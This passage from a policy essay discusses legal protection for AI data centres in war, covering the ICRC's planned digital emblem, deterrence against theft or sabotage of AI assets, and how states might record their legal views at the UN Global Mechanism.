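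Fear of a rival's progress also makes restraint harder. India and Pakistan each already had a nuclear programme that the other could not hope to eliminate, but a government that still believed it could stop its rival's AI project might refuse to rule out attacking it.

D'Cunha and Vignati explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the ICRC's planned digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross, would mark protection the law already gives without adding to it. No central body would approve each use. An attacker could check for the emblem without alerting the system's owner, just as a soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without the medics knowing.

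This secrecy makes attackers more willing to check for the emblem but also makes a breach harder to prove. A hospital might be able to show that B deleted its records, but not that B had seen the emblem first. B would still be in the wrong, because the records have the same protection without an emblem.

A dedicated group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, began work on the emblem in July 2025. Once it is finished, states would have to write it into the law of armed conflict. The emblem would give almost no protection to a commercial training cluster. In a shared data centre, hackers could avoid the marked hospital systems, but a missile would destroy them along with everything else.

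D'Cunha and Vignati suggest that the same technology could later carry other signs, including those for civil defence and dangerous forces. The civil defence sign might suit the air-raid alert systems that Ukraine accuses Russia of trying to disrupt. The dangerous forces sign would be relevant to data centres only if states first gave them protection similar to that of nuclear power stations.

A state can announce what it will do if someone attacks its AI infrastructure. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank ways of improving AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first in importance. Their ranking reflects how worried they are about hostile states, but it is not evidence that deterrence would work.

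Theft and sabotage need separate treatment. If Washington threatened severe punishment for copying model weights, it would condemn something close to what its own spies do, and rivals might not believe the threat. A threat to respond to the physical destruction of a cluster would be more credible. It would also help restrain the United States, because a government that calls such destruction an armed attack on itself can hardly call it harmless when done to China. Supporters of preventive strikes may dislike declared responses for that reason.

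If a state promised to burn one civilian data centre for each one it lost, it would be adopting the kind of exchange seen between Russia and Ukraine as its policy. It could instead promise sanctions, lawful countermeasures and, after an armed attack, force against military objectives.

The Global Mechanism, the UN forum on cybersecurity, is the obvious place to discuss armies' use of civilian data centres, and the ICRC has asked it to take up the issue. In October 2024, the states and Red Cross societies at an international conference in Geneva set an encouraging precedent by agreeing that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of cyber activities in war. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are separately preparing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply AI to armed forces. These could help companies and armies decide who should assess the risk to a data centre they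 share with civilians.

The forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Some may also object that a drone strike is not a cyber operation and should be discussed elsewhere. Any agreed text would probably be voluntary and general, and a government already at war might ignore it.

States could still use the sessions to record their legal views, which requires nobody else's consent. Each could say whether a company's importance to an enemy's AI industry can ever be enough to make its data centre a military objective. If most said no, their answers would be evidence of *opinio juris* even without an agreed text. The United States might find it awkward to say no, because it accepts attacks on some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort and would have to explain why a leading AI company's data centre was not one of them.
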